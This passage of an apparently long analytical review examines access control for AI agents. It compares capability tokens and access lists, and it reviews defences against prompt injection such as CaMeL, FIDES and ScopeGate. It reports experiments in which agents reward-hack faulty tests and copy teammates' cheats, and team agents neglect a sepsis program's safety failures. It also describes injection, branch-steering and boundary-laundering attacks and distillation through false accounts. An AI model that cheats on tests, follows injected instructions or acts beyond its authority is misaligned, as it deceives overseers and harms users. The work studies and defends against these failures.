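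Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which relies heavily on alignment training, gave a gloomier general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The consequences of a model believing a false message depend on what other safeguards are in place. If an injected message falsely claims that the developer has approved access to every layer, the second agent's token still blocks layer 12, even if the model believes the message. But if the message claims that the developer has approved publishing the results, and the agent can already read them and send email, its tokens will not stop it from sending them out. Unless a filter catches the outgoing email, the results stay private only if the model treats the claim as unconfirmed.

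## Whether there is a lasting principal for a rule to name

South and colleagues' ID tokens, Tallam's composite principal and Horton's labelled stubs all attach a name to whoever is acting. A name helps only if it still refers to the same thing when someone relies on it, and an agent that starts, copies itself and stops within minutes may not last that long. This is a serious problem for access lists, but capabilities depend much less on lasting names.

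### What each theory takes for granted

Access lists depend on a nearly constant set of principals, and Miller and colleagues note that usually only an administrator can add to it. They see this stability as the appeal of access lists, because administrators can list and reason about principals they know, such as people. In a capability system, any program can create new subjects as it runs and give each one its own access, which Miller and colleagues call "dynamic subject creation". An evaluator's agent in such a system can start fifty helpers without anyone registering them first.

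Capability theory instead makes an assumption about what a holder is. Miller and Shapiro define an "instance" as code combined with state, which is a changeable set of references to other objects. An instance acts only when it receives a message, and its code determines how it reacts. A "loader" creates an instance from its code and a list of initial references, then returns the only reference to the new instance. This definition doesn't require an instance to last or to have a name that anyone else knows.

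Their word "subject" is looser. It means the smallest unit to which a particular system can grant separate access, which might be all the processes under one user account, all running copies of one program, or a single instance. Anyone applying the theory to a language model therefore has to choose the unit.

### Which part of an agent is the holder?

The candidates are the model's weights, one running copy of them, one conversation, and the developer.

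The weights fit the definition of code, since they are data that determines how something reacts. But the same weights serve thousands of customers at once, so a grant to the weights would give every customer's agent access to every other customer's files. A running copy on a server has the same problem on a smaller scale, because one server can handle many customers' conversations. An agent's next call may also go to a different server. The developer lasts much longer and can answer for what happens, so it is a good principal, but it is far too broad to hold the grant.

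A conversation is close to being a principal, because it has its own state, the accumulated prompt, and begins and ends at definite times. However, the access tokens belong in the surrounding software, outside the prompt. The best fit is therefore one run of the agent loop, which consists of the surrounding software, the tokens and keys it keeps, the accumulated prompt, and the model it calls. The software and the model's weights are the principal's code, and everything else is its state.

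A problem with this choice is that half the code may belong to somebody else. The evaluator controls the software that runs its agents, but if those agents call a hosted model, the company that hosts it can change the weights.

### Updates, forks and notes

Suppose that company updates the model on day 12 and keeps the same name. Miller and Shapiro's access-control model has no operation for replacing an instance's code, so strictly speaking, the agent that makes the next call is a new instance. The token will not reflect the change. In the earlier example, the evaluator's tokens specified the version of the model under test, but not which model was driving the agents.

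The token's limits still hold after the update, so the new model cannot read layer 12 either. But any earlier judgment about the holder's conduct no longer applies. An AgentCap trust score of 0.8, for instance, would describe the behaviour of a model that the agent no longer uses. A token could also name the model version the agent uses, but the grantor would then depend on the hosting company to report updates.

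Forking is easier to handle. If the evaluator's software copies only an agent's prompt, the copy has all the original's information but none of its access. If the software also copies the private key, both agents can sign requests as the same subject, so the developer's server cannot tell them apart or cut off one without the other. It is safer to treat the fork as a new subject, with its own key and a token derived from the original's token. An access list could do the same only if somebody added an account for each fork.

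Many agents also leave notes for a successor. The notes contain information, and possibly instructions, but they don't give the successor access unless someone has written an access token into them. Experiments are needed to find out whether the successor also picks up bad habits from them.

### Code plus state, or a reader of instructions?

There is a good argument that a language model raises no new difficulty for the theory. Its weights stay fixed during a conversation, and its output depends on those weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to choose each token. The Python interpreter is similarly a fixed program whose behavior depends on the script it runs, and a capability system can confine it like any other program. The random numbers are no obstacle either, because Miller and Shapiro already allow for messages from outside the system.

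The reply is that a model treats text it reads as new instructions. Each web page or file can in effect add to its program, so issuing a token does not settle what the holder will do with it. Even someone with the model's weights and all the surrounding code can't say what the agent will do after it opens an email, though they could work out what a ten-line forwarder will do with any message by reading its code.

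The first argument is right about the definition, which requires behaviour to follow from code and state but does not require that anyone can predict it. The rule that only connectivity begets connectivity also applies to programs that nobody has inspected. The reply matters for the tighter bounds that Miller and Shapiro get by relying on the known behaviour of particular programs, and for anyone who grants access because a model has behaved well before.

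### The same weights with a cheat in view

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on how far an agent's conduct can change while its weights and rules stay the same. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, of which 16,129 used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to alter the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not finish. An agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of teammates' submitted code, which was usually labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

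Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In live teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record and compared three models:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
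| **GPT-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate of cheating probably comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, though they had no example to copy. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

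Rejecting a cheat did not undo its influence. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance.

These results count against any rule that trusts a model because of its past conduct, since the same weights cheated 7% of the time in one case and 94% in another. But the choice of model still matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

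Vaid also tested whether cheating carries over to a new problem with an empty record. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The tendency to cheat mostly stayed within the conversation, which supports treating a single run as the holder and gives operators a reason to replace long-running agents with fresh ones. However, this evidence comes from one model and short programming problems, and a memory system that saved whole transcripts might carry over much more than brief notes.

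Narrower tokens would have prevented few of these cheats. An agent can't rewrite the test if its token doesn't let it edit the test file, but it can still cheat by submitting code that returns the wrong answer the test expects, and it needs permission to submit code to do its task.

Limiting what agents can read looks more promising. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But agents work in teams to use each other's work, and a grantor who cut off all reading would lose that benefit. Cheating also does not always spread. On the second of the two problems Vaid gave these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

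### Nine agents and nobody in charge

A team can also behave worse than its members without any bad example to copy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software jobs to single agents and to teams of nine. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders running on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models and ran most combinations about 30 times.

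One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing one agent, or testing a team on only one job, would not have predicted both results.

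Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they did notice. Once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage across the five models fell from 24 points to 4. For the recommender, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap with only one model, Opus 4.7.

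The coders shared a workspace and had tools for editing files, so lack of access does not explain why they left the faults alone. The main failure was that nobody checked the whole program, so a full log showing who wrote each part would not have helped much either.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The team needed one responsible member for the length of the job, but that member's identity did not have to last after the job ended.

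This remedy conflicts with the simplest form of narrow access, in which each coder's token covers only that coder's part of the program. The grantor would have to make an exception for the safety lead, because otherwise the lead could find a fault in someone else's part and be unable to fix it.

### One company behind thousands of accounts

People and companies last longer than agents, but an access list names their accounts, and one company can open thousands. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that competitors had done this to copy their models. The technique, distillation, trains a weaker model on a stronger one's replies. Developers routinely distill their own models, but their terms forbid outsiders from distilling them.

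Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it found that Chinese companies were getting access through resellers. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. The table combines figures from that report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), and Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes.

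| Company | Period or date of disclosure | False accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax** | Disclosed in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| **Alibaba** | 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| **Moonshot** | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 |
| **Zhipu** | Ten days in June | 273 | Over 3 million |
| **Xiaomi** | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |

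Anthropic later counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. Other developers have released less detail. Google Cloud described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Alibaba's figures for April to June work out to about 26 exchanges per account per day. An ordinary agent can make hundreds of calls for a single request, so a limit on each account would have caught very little. Banning accounts didn't work well either, because when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

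An account can also hide several parties. Some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. Anthropic could learn nothing about these customers from the name on the account, and the customers did not know that Anthropic was receiving their questions.

Capabilities would not have solved this, because they control what happens after access is granted, and here the developer was deceived about whom it was granting access to. If each account had received a token with its own call budget, the 25,000 accounts could still have used 25,000 budgets between them. Tying tokens to private keys would have made stolen API keys much less useful, but a reseller with a valid account could still have forwarded other people's requests.

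Anthropic responded by trying to identify the particular company behind suspicious activity and act against all of that company's access at once. It can also require an account's owner to verify their identity. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends that AI developers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, since a campaign spread across all of them may look harmless to each.

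Anthropic also made Claude's replies less useful for training, for instance by having it summarise its reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data these companies collected by around 90% to 99%.

### Designs that survive an unstable principal

Narrow tokens work well for agents that come and go, provided each agent has its own key and the server counts every call against the original budget. The tokens' limits hold even if an agent is a minute old, a fork of another agent or running on a model that changed overnight. Access lists can't track agents this closely, but they are still a reasonable way to record which organisations a developer deals with.

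Trust scores and reputations are the most fragile because they depend on an agent's past conduct predicting what it will do next. In Vaid's experiments, one new entry in a shared file was often enough to make that prediction fail. A low score can still be a good reason to cut off an agent's access, but a high score is a weak reason to expand it.

A lasting principal is still necessary at the start of the chain. Somebody has to sign the contract and answer for damage, and a ban has to keep applying to whoever received it. Call budgets are also little use if one company can collect thousands of them. In the evaluator's case, the developer needs to know which organisation it is dealing with but doesn't need to recognise the agents below it, since it can hold the organisation responsible for all of them.

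Repeating Vaid's test of carried-over notes with more models, longer jobs and fuller memory would help show whether a single run is the right unit to grant access to. Giving the old and new versions of an updated model the same tokens and tasks would help show whether an update should cancel existing grants. If Anthropic broke down its 90% to 99% reduction by method, other developers could see how much came from identifying the companies behind the accounts and how much from making Claude's replies less useful to copy.

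## Whether a model can keep the authority of different parties apart

One run of an agent loop may be the best choice of holder for a token, but a single run processes text from many parties. An agent that pays a company's invoices might have one token for making payments and another for reading an inbox that anyone can email. Two capabilities would have made Hardy's compiler safe because its code would always have used one for statistics and the other for debugging output. In an agent, the model's output, rather than fixed code, determines which tool is called at each step and with what values, and anything in the prompt can influence that output.

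### Attacks that capabilities do not prevent

In 2016 Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. Their paper, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, treats a program as a series of parts, each with a maximum authority. One part is left blank for an attacker who wants to change certain locations in memory. The attacker can fill it with any code, but that code runs with only the attacker's authority.

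The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for each of those locations, at least one of these conditions holds when it finishes:

- **The attacker has no control.** The location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker supplied.
- **The attacker needs no deputy.** The attacker's own code could have written that value there directly.

Hardy's compiler fails both tests, because the customer determined what ended up in a file that the customer could not write to. Capabilities prevent this attack, but they do not help with the following program, simplified from one of the paper's examples:

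```
if flag then
    record := 41
else
    record := 42
```

The attacker can change `flag` but not `record`. The deputy has had the capability to write to `record` from the start. By setting `flag` to true, the attacker makes the deputy write 41 to `record`. The deputy uses the right capability on the location its programmer intended, but the attacker chose the contents. Capabilities stop attackers who have to name the target, but here the attacker only influences the deputy's choice.

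Rajani and colleagues compared capabilities with two ways of tracking where data came from:

| What the attacker does | Capabilities | Tracking copied data | Tracking all influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names the location to overwrite** | Prevent it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| **Supplies the value that the deputy writes** | Do not | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| **Influences which value the deputy chooses** | Do not | Does not | Prevents it |

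Capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks under two restrictions. No trusted part of the program may start with a capability to write to a location that the attacker wants but cannot reach, and memory must not contain such a capability either. The attacker cannot supply one, so nobody ever writes to those locations. A payments agent under these restrictions could not make payments, and the paper itself describes its restricted language as "useless for almost all practical purposes".

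Tracking works better because it records where a choice came from, whereas a capability only establishes that the deputy may write to a location. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that contributed to it, and refuses to write the value to a location whose owner is more trusted than that source. The fuller version also tracks influence through branches, so everything the program writes inside `if flag` counts as influenced by `flag`. The researchers proved that this version prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, with no restrictions on programs or memory.

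It also blocks some harmless programs, and some influence from untrusted people is legitimate. In the paper's version of Hardy's story, for example, the compiler writes the bill itself, and a customer who submits a longer program should pay more. The programmer can therefore mark part of a program as "endorsed", meaning that it deliberately acts on untrusted data, and the system doesn't apply the origin check there.

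### How closely an agent fits the proof

An agent violates the restrictions as soon as it starts, because its surrounding software holds tokens for the things an attacker wants to change. An email can supply a value by altering the amount of a payment, or influence a choice by persuading the agent to approve a refund. The proof that capabilities are not enough therefore applies to agents too.

Narrower tokens leave an attacker less to influence. If a token permits one payment of £40 to one account, the attacker can affect only whether and when the agent pays. This works well when somebody knows the right values in advance, but people often use agents to find those values, as in the request "pay the invoice in my inbox".

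The proof that tracking is enough applies less well to models. A system can trace every branch in a conventional program and what it depended on, but any part of a model's prompt may affect any part of its output. The cautious rule is to give everything the model writes the label of the least trusted text it has read. A system that applied this rule strictly would have to refuse every payment after the model read one email from a stranger. Designs that track origins therefore try to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the choices.

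The proof also covers only what an attacker can make a deputy write, so it doesn't address leaks through permitted channels.

### A menu of tools does not check each call

Popular software for building agents does much less than track origins. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. The "capability gates" are lists of tools that an agent may call, not unforgeable tokens. Mellafe Zuvic examined whether the software, by default, checks the actual values in each call against a policy before running the call.

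All three limit which tools the model can call, but none checks the values in this way. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool that the model named and run it with the model's values. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not that the agent should be paying that account. Stripe's toolkit can also limit the permitted actions and what the API key can do, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model wrote. Developers can add their own checks or require human approval. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may do more.

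Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and applies five rules:

1. **Scope:** the policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization:** restricted values, such as the account to pay, must be on an approved list.
3. **Money ceiling:** the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
4. **Idempotency:** where the policy requires it, the call must have a trusted key that helps prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice.
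5. **Default deny:** ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every check, including when a check crashes.

The policy must never use anything the model wrote, because an injection could then add an account to the approved list and defeat the second rule.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prewritten attempts to get around it. The same test had earlier exposed a flaw in a prototype, which accepted an amount that was not a number. In a second test, an attacking model got 40 turns and saw the reason for each refusal. None of its 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test.

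A companion test of 27 models measured how often such a gate would be needed. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for fifteen flagship models. The test environment blocked any real effect, so these rates count attempted thefts only. Rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 1, so price is a poor guide to a model's behaviour.

The audit is the strongest part of this work because anyone can check the same versions of the code. The test results are weaker evidence because one person wrote the gate, the attacks and the benchmark, and the payments were simulated. Even if the 29 attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 10%.

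ScopeGate also does not track where information comes from. If a company has approved two suppliers, an email from one could cause the agent to pay that supplier money owed to the other, and the payment would pass all five checks. AgentCap goes further by checking whether sensitive values have support from a trusted source.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. The software developer Simon Willison had suggested such a split in 2023. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he called "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

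Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
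2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the chat messages in a variable, with labels recording where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must return an email address.
4. It stores the address in a second variable, with labels that reflect its origin in the chat.
5. Before sending anything, it runs a policy function that examines the tool, the values and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call.

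In CaMeL, a hidden instruction in the chat cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return a wrong value, such as the wrong address. Only the policy function can guard against this, for instance by refusing to write to any address from an untrusted source.

The "capabilities" in CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") are labels on data, not unforgeable tokens that give a program access to something. CaMeL mainly uses what older work calls information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and restricts where it may go. Its results are therefore better evidence for tracking where data came from than for using tokens that grant narrow access.

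Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before it runs. One of their policies requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a possible path through the program skips the approval, their software reports that path to the planning model, which can write a new program. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the disconnection, after running the earlier steps.

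### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks that AgentCap's developers also used. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment specified in a document. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack.

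Later tests found much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's released code to their test, which may explain some of the gap. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policy checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs. Turning the checks off roughly doubled the number of completed runs but allowed some attacks to succeed.

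Agents using CaMeL complete fewer tasks even without the policy checks, because the planning model has to write code for data it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. With CaMeL in every agent but no policy checks, the completion rates of five models fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, fell by an average of 13.4 points, so this part of the drop may keep shrinking as models improve, although better models still cannot complete tasks that a policy forbids.

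Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, object instead that CaMeL trusts the user's whole request, so someone who persuades a user to paste in a malicious message can reach the planning model directly. CaMeL also doesn't inspect the agent's final reply, which could repeat a hidden instruction to a person who then follows it. They suggest screening requests and replies, which may catch some attacks but, unlike CaMeL's separation, gives no guarantee.

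### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planning model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread or have a quarantined model process it. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then marks the conversation as untrusted, and the policy blocks tool calls that have serious consequences.

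FIDES can also reveal a small part of the data to the planning model. If a user asks the agent to check the inbox for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planning model needs to know whether there is a request. The quarantined model can return just "yes" or "no", and a policy may let the planning model act on the answer. A stranger's email then influences a trusted program's choice, as `flag` did. Costa and colleagues accept this because one bit is too small to contain an injected instruction. That is reasonable for a calendar entry, but if the question is whether to approve a refund, an attacker only needs to control that one bit.

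The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo without this feature. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agent, no policy checks** | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| **Ordinary agent, policy checks** | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| **FIDES, policy checks** | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

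The researchers counted 152 genuine successful attacks on the ordinary agent without checks, and none on the same agent with checks or on FIDES, which used the same checks. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, and about 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. But with GPT-4o, FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the agent without checks.

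The perfect security score also depended on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attackers would use.

AgentDojo may understate how much defences reduce the number of tasks agents complete, because many of its tasks have predictable steps. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that change more as the agents work. Under attack, GPT-4o without a defence completed about half the tasks on each benchmark, but with any of the defences built on it, it completed far fewer on AgentDyn. The best defence in the comparison was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. It completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn, while successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

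### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In their demonstration, an organising agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, had it summarised, and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. A hidden instruction in the database never reached the planning models in the first two agents, but the organising agent included the summary in its request to the third. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and the agent also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

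The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents. They prove that any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source has this weakness if the agents can pass on what their tools return, which they must do to be of much use to each other.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request in two. The instruction may not depend on any tool's output, and everything that does goes into variables that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. The interpreter enforces the split. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model and no policy checks:

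| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL closed this gap, and its average task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was only 3.2 points lower than that of CaMeL in each agent.

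The newest models in the table resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL, so this test shows its drawbacks more clearly than its benefit. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in a large test. A developer who uses a strong model for low-stakes work might reasonably do without CaMeL, but there is good reason to use it if the agent moves money.

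The outside evaluator's agents need the same split. The first agent should not put any text from the replies it collects into its instructions to the second. Restricting the second agent's token to layer 40 limits which activations the agent can read, but not whose instructions it follows.

### Influence that remains

A plan written in advance can still contain choices that untrusted data can influence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything the agent might encounter. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

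Foerster and colleagues then used misleading items on web pages to make the quarantined model report something false, so that the agent took a branch that suited the attacker. They call this "branch steering", and it is the `flag` attack on a larger scale. Policies are hard to write for these agents because the same click can close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Having a second model check the first one's observations can help, but it does not guarantee that the agent takes the right branch.

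CaMeL's tracking also misses some influence through branches. Garby and colleagues point out that it labels a variable when a branch changes it, but not when the program skips the branch, even though an unchanged variable can also reveal the result of the test. To close such gaps, they designed a small programming language, LLMbda, and used a proof checker to verify that its labels follow influence through branches as well as copies. The guarantee does not cover what someone can learn from whether a program finishes.

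Randori, an agent they built in this language, completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks on. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Separating planning from reading prevented many of the attacks, because in about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include. Randori's plans can also endorse particular untrusted data, as in Rajani and colleagues' language. The planning model decides what to endorse before the agent reads the data, so an attacker cannot use the data to influence that decision.

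Both successful attacks were on the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. With endorsement turned off, Randori blocked the attack but also could not complete the task when the file was genuine. Labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file, and the user had asked the agent to follow whatever the file said. A payment token limited to the expected supplier and a maximum amount would not detect the false bill, but it would prevent payment to anyone else.

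## Whether narrowing a token narrows what its holder can bring about

A payment token limited to one supplier stops an agent from paying anyone else directly. The agent may still cause such a payment by asking another program with a broader token to make it. The effect of narrowing a token therefore depends on which programs its holder can reach and how they respond to requests.

### Alice, Bob and the account file

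Miller and Shapiro separate permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do directly to the objects it can access. Its authority covers everything it can cause to happen, including through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a Unix computer's account file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file. That authority comes from Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to Bob, and her passing the text on.

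Miller and Shapiro criticise an older proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. A list of permissions would omit anyone who reaches the object through a forwarder, so it becomes less useful as grantors follow good practice and hand out revocable access. Miller and Shapiro add that Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to give each program the least privilege it needs could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

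The outside evaluator has this problem too. Its second agent has a token for layer 40 only, but the first agent can read all 40 layers and send the second agent messages. If the second agent asks for layer 12 and the first agent sends it, the second agent has authority to read a layer that its token excludes. The developer's server receives only a permitted request from the first agent.

### Two limits on authority

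Nobody can predict in general whether Bob will ever gain access to the file, but Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to calculate an upper limit on his authority.

An "arrangement-only" bound considers only which programs can reach which objects and each other. It assumes every program is hostile and might pass on anything it can. If no path leads from the file to Bob, the bound reliably rules out his getting access, but if a path exists, it shows only that he might. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. It assumes that agents may coordinate and share results, traces which agents can influence which others, and flags risky combinations of separately authorised rights for review.

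A "partially behavioural" bound is tighter because it also relies on what some of the programs are known to do. For example, a forwarder that gives Bob revocable access to a file has a capability for the file and can communicate with Bob, so judging by the arrangement alone, it might give him that capability. Reading its code is enough to confirm that it never does. Miller and Shapiro also describe a "data diode", a few lines of code that pass whole numbers from one program to another, with nothing passing back, and never pass capabilities. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds.

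The arrangement-only bound for the evaluator's second agent is all 40 layers, as it would be with a broad token. Narrowing the token still helps, because an attacker who controls only the second agent now needs the first agent's cooperation. But to lower the bound, the evaluator has to change the arrangement or rely on some program's behaviour. It could have ordinary software start the second agent and give the first agent no way to send it messages. Or it could put a short program between the two agents that passes on only file names.

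Miller and Shapiro advise using the bound based on arrangement alone for potential adversaries, and relying on behaviour only when we have good reason to think we understand it.

### When the program in the middle is a model

The evaluator might instead rely on the first agent, because its developer trained it to refuse requests for data that another agent may not see. Some evidence supports trusting models this way. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant that could share when its user was free but not why the user was busy. They kept the free times the same and varied the hidden reason. The model's replies never leaked the reason in 80 trials.

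However, 80 trials without a leak are still consistent with a leak rate of up to 3.7%, and they cover one model on one kind of task. Vaid's experiments on cheating showed that a rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. Testing can't establish a bound on authority, which has to hold every time, because it only estimates how often a model misbehaves.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no method can verify safety for every agent that can run programs. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the harmless program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

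Real agents have limited memory and time, so in principle the question always has an answer. But Franco and Gershenson prove that finding it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. A tester who can only run the agent may have to try every possible context. If a context has L entries and each can take B + 1 values, the worst case is:

(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

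Ten entries with ten possible values each give 10 billion contexts. A real prompt has thousands of entries, each with many thousands of possible values.

These are worst cases, and the same impossibility result applies to ordinary programs. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. Such a proof is probably feasible for a ten-line forwarder, but harder for a language model, which has billions of weights and no precise specification to check them against. The result also concerns recognising a dangerous program from its description, which is much harder than checking whether a request names layer 40.

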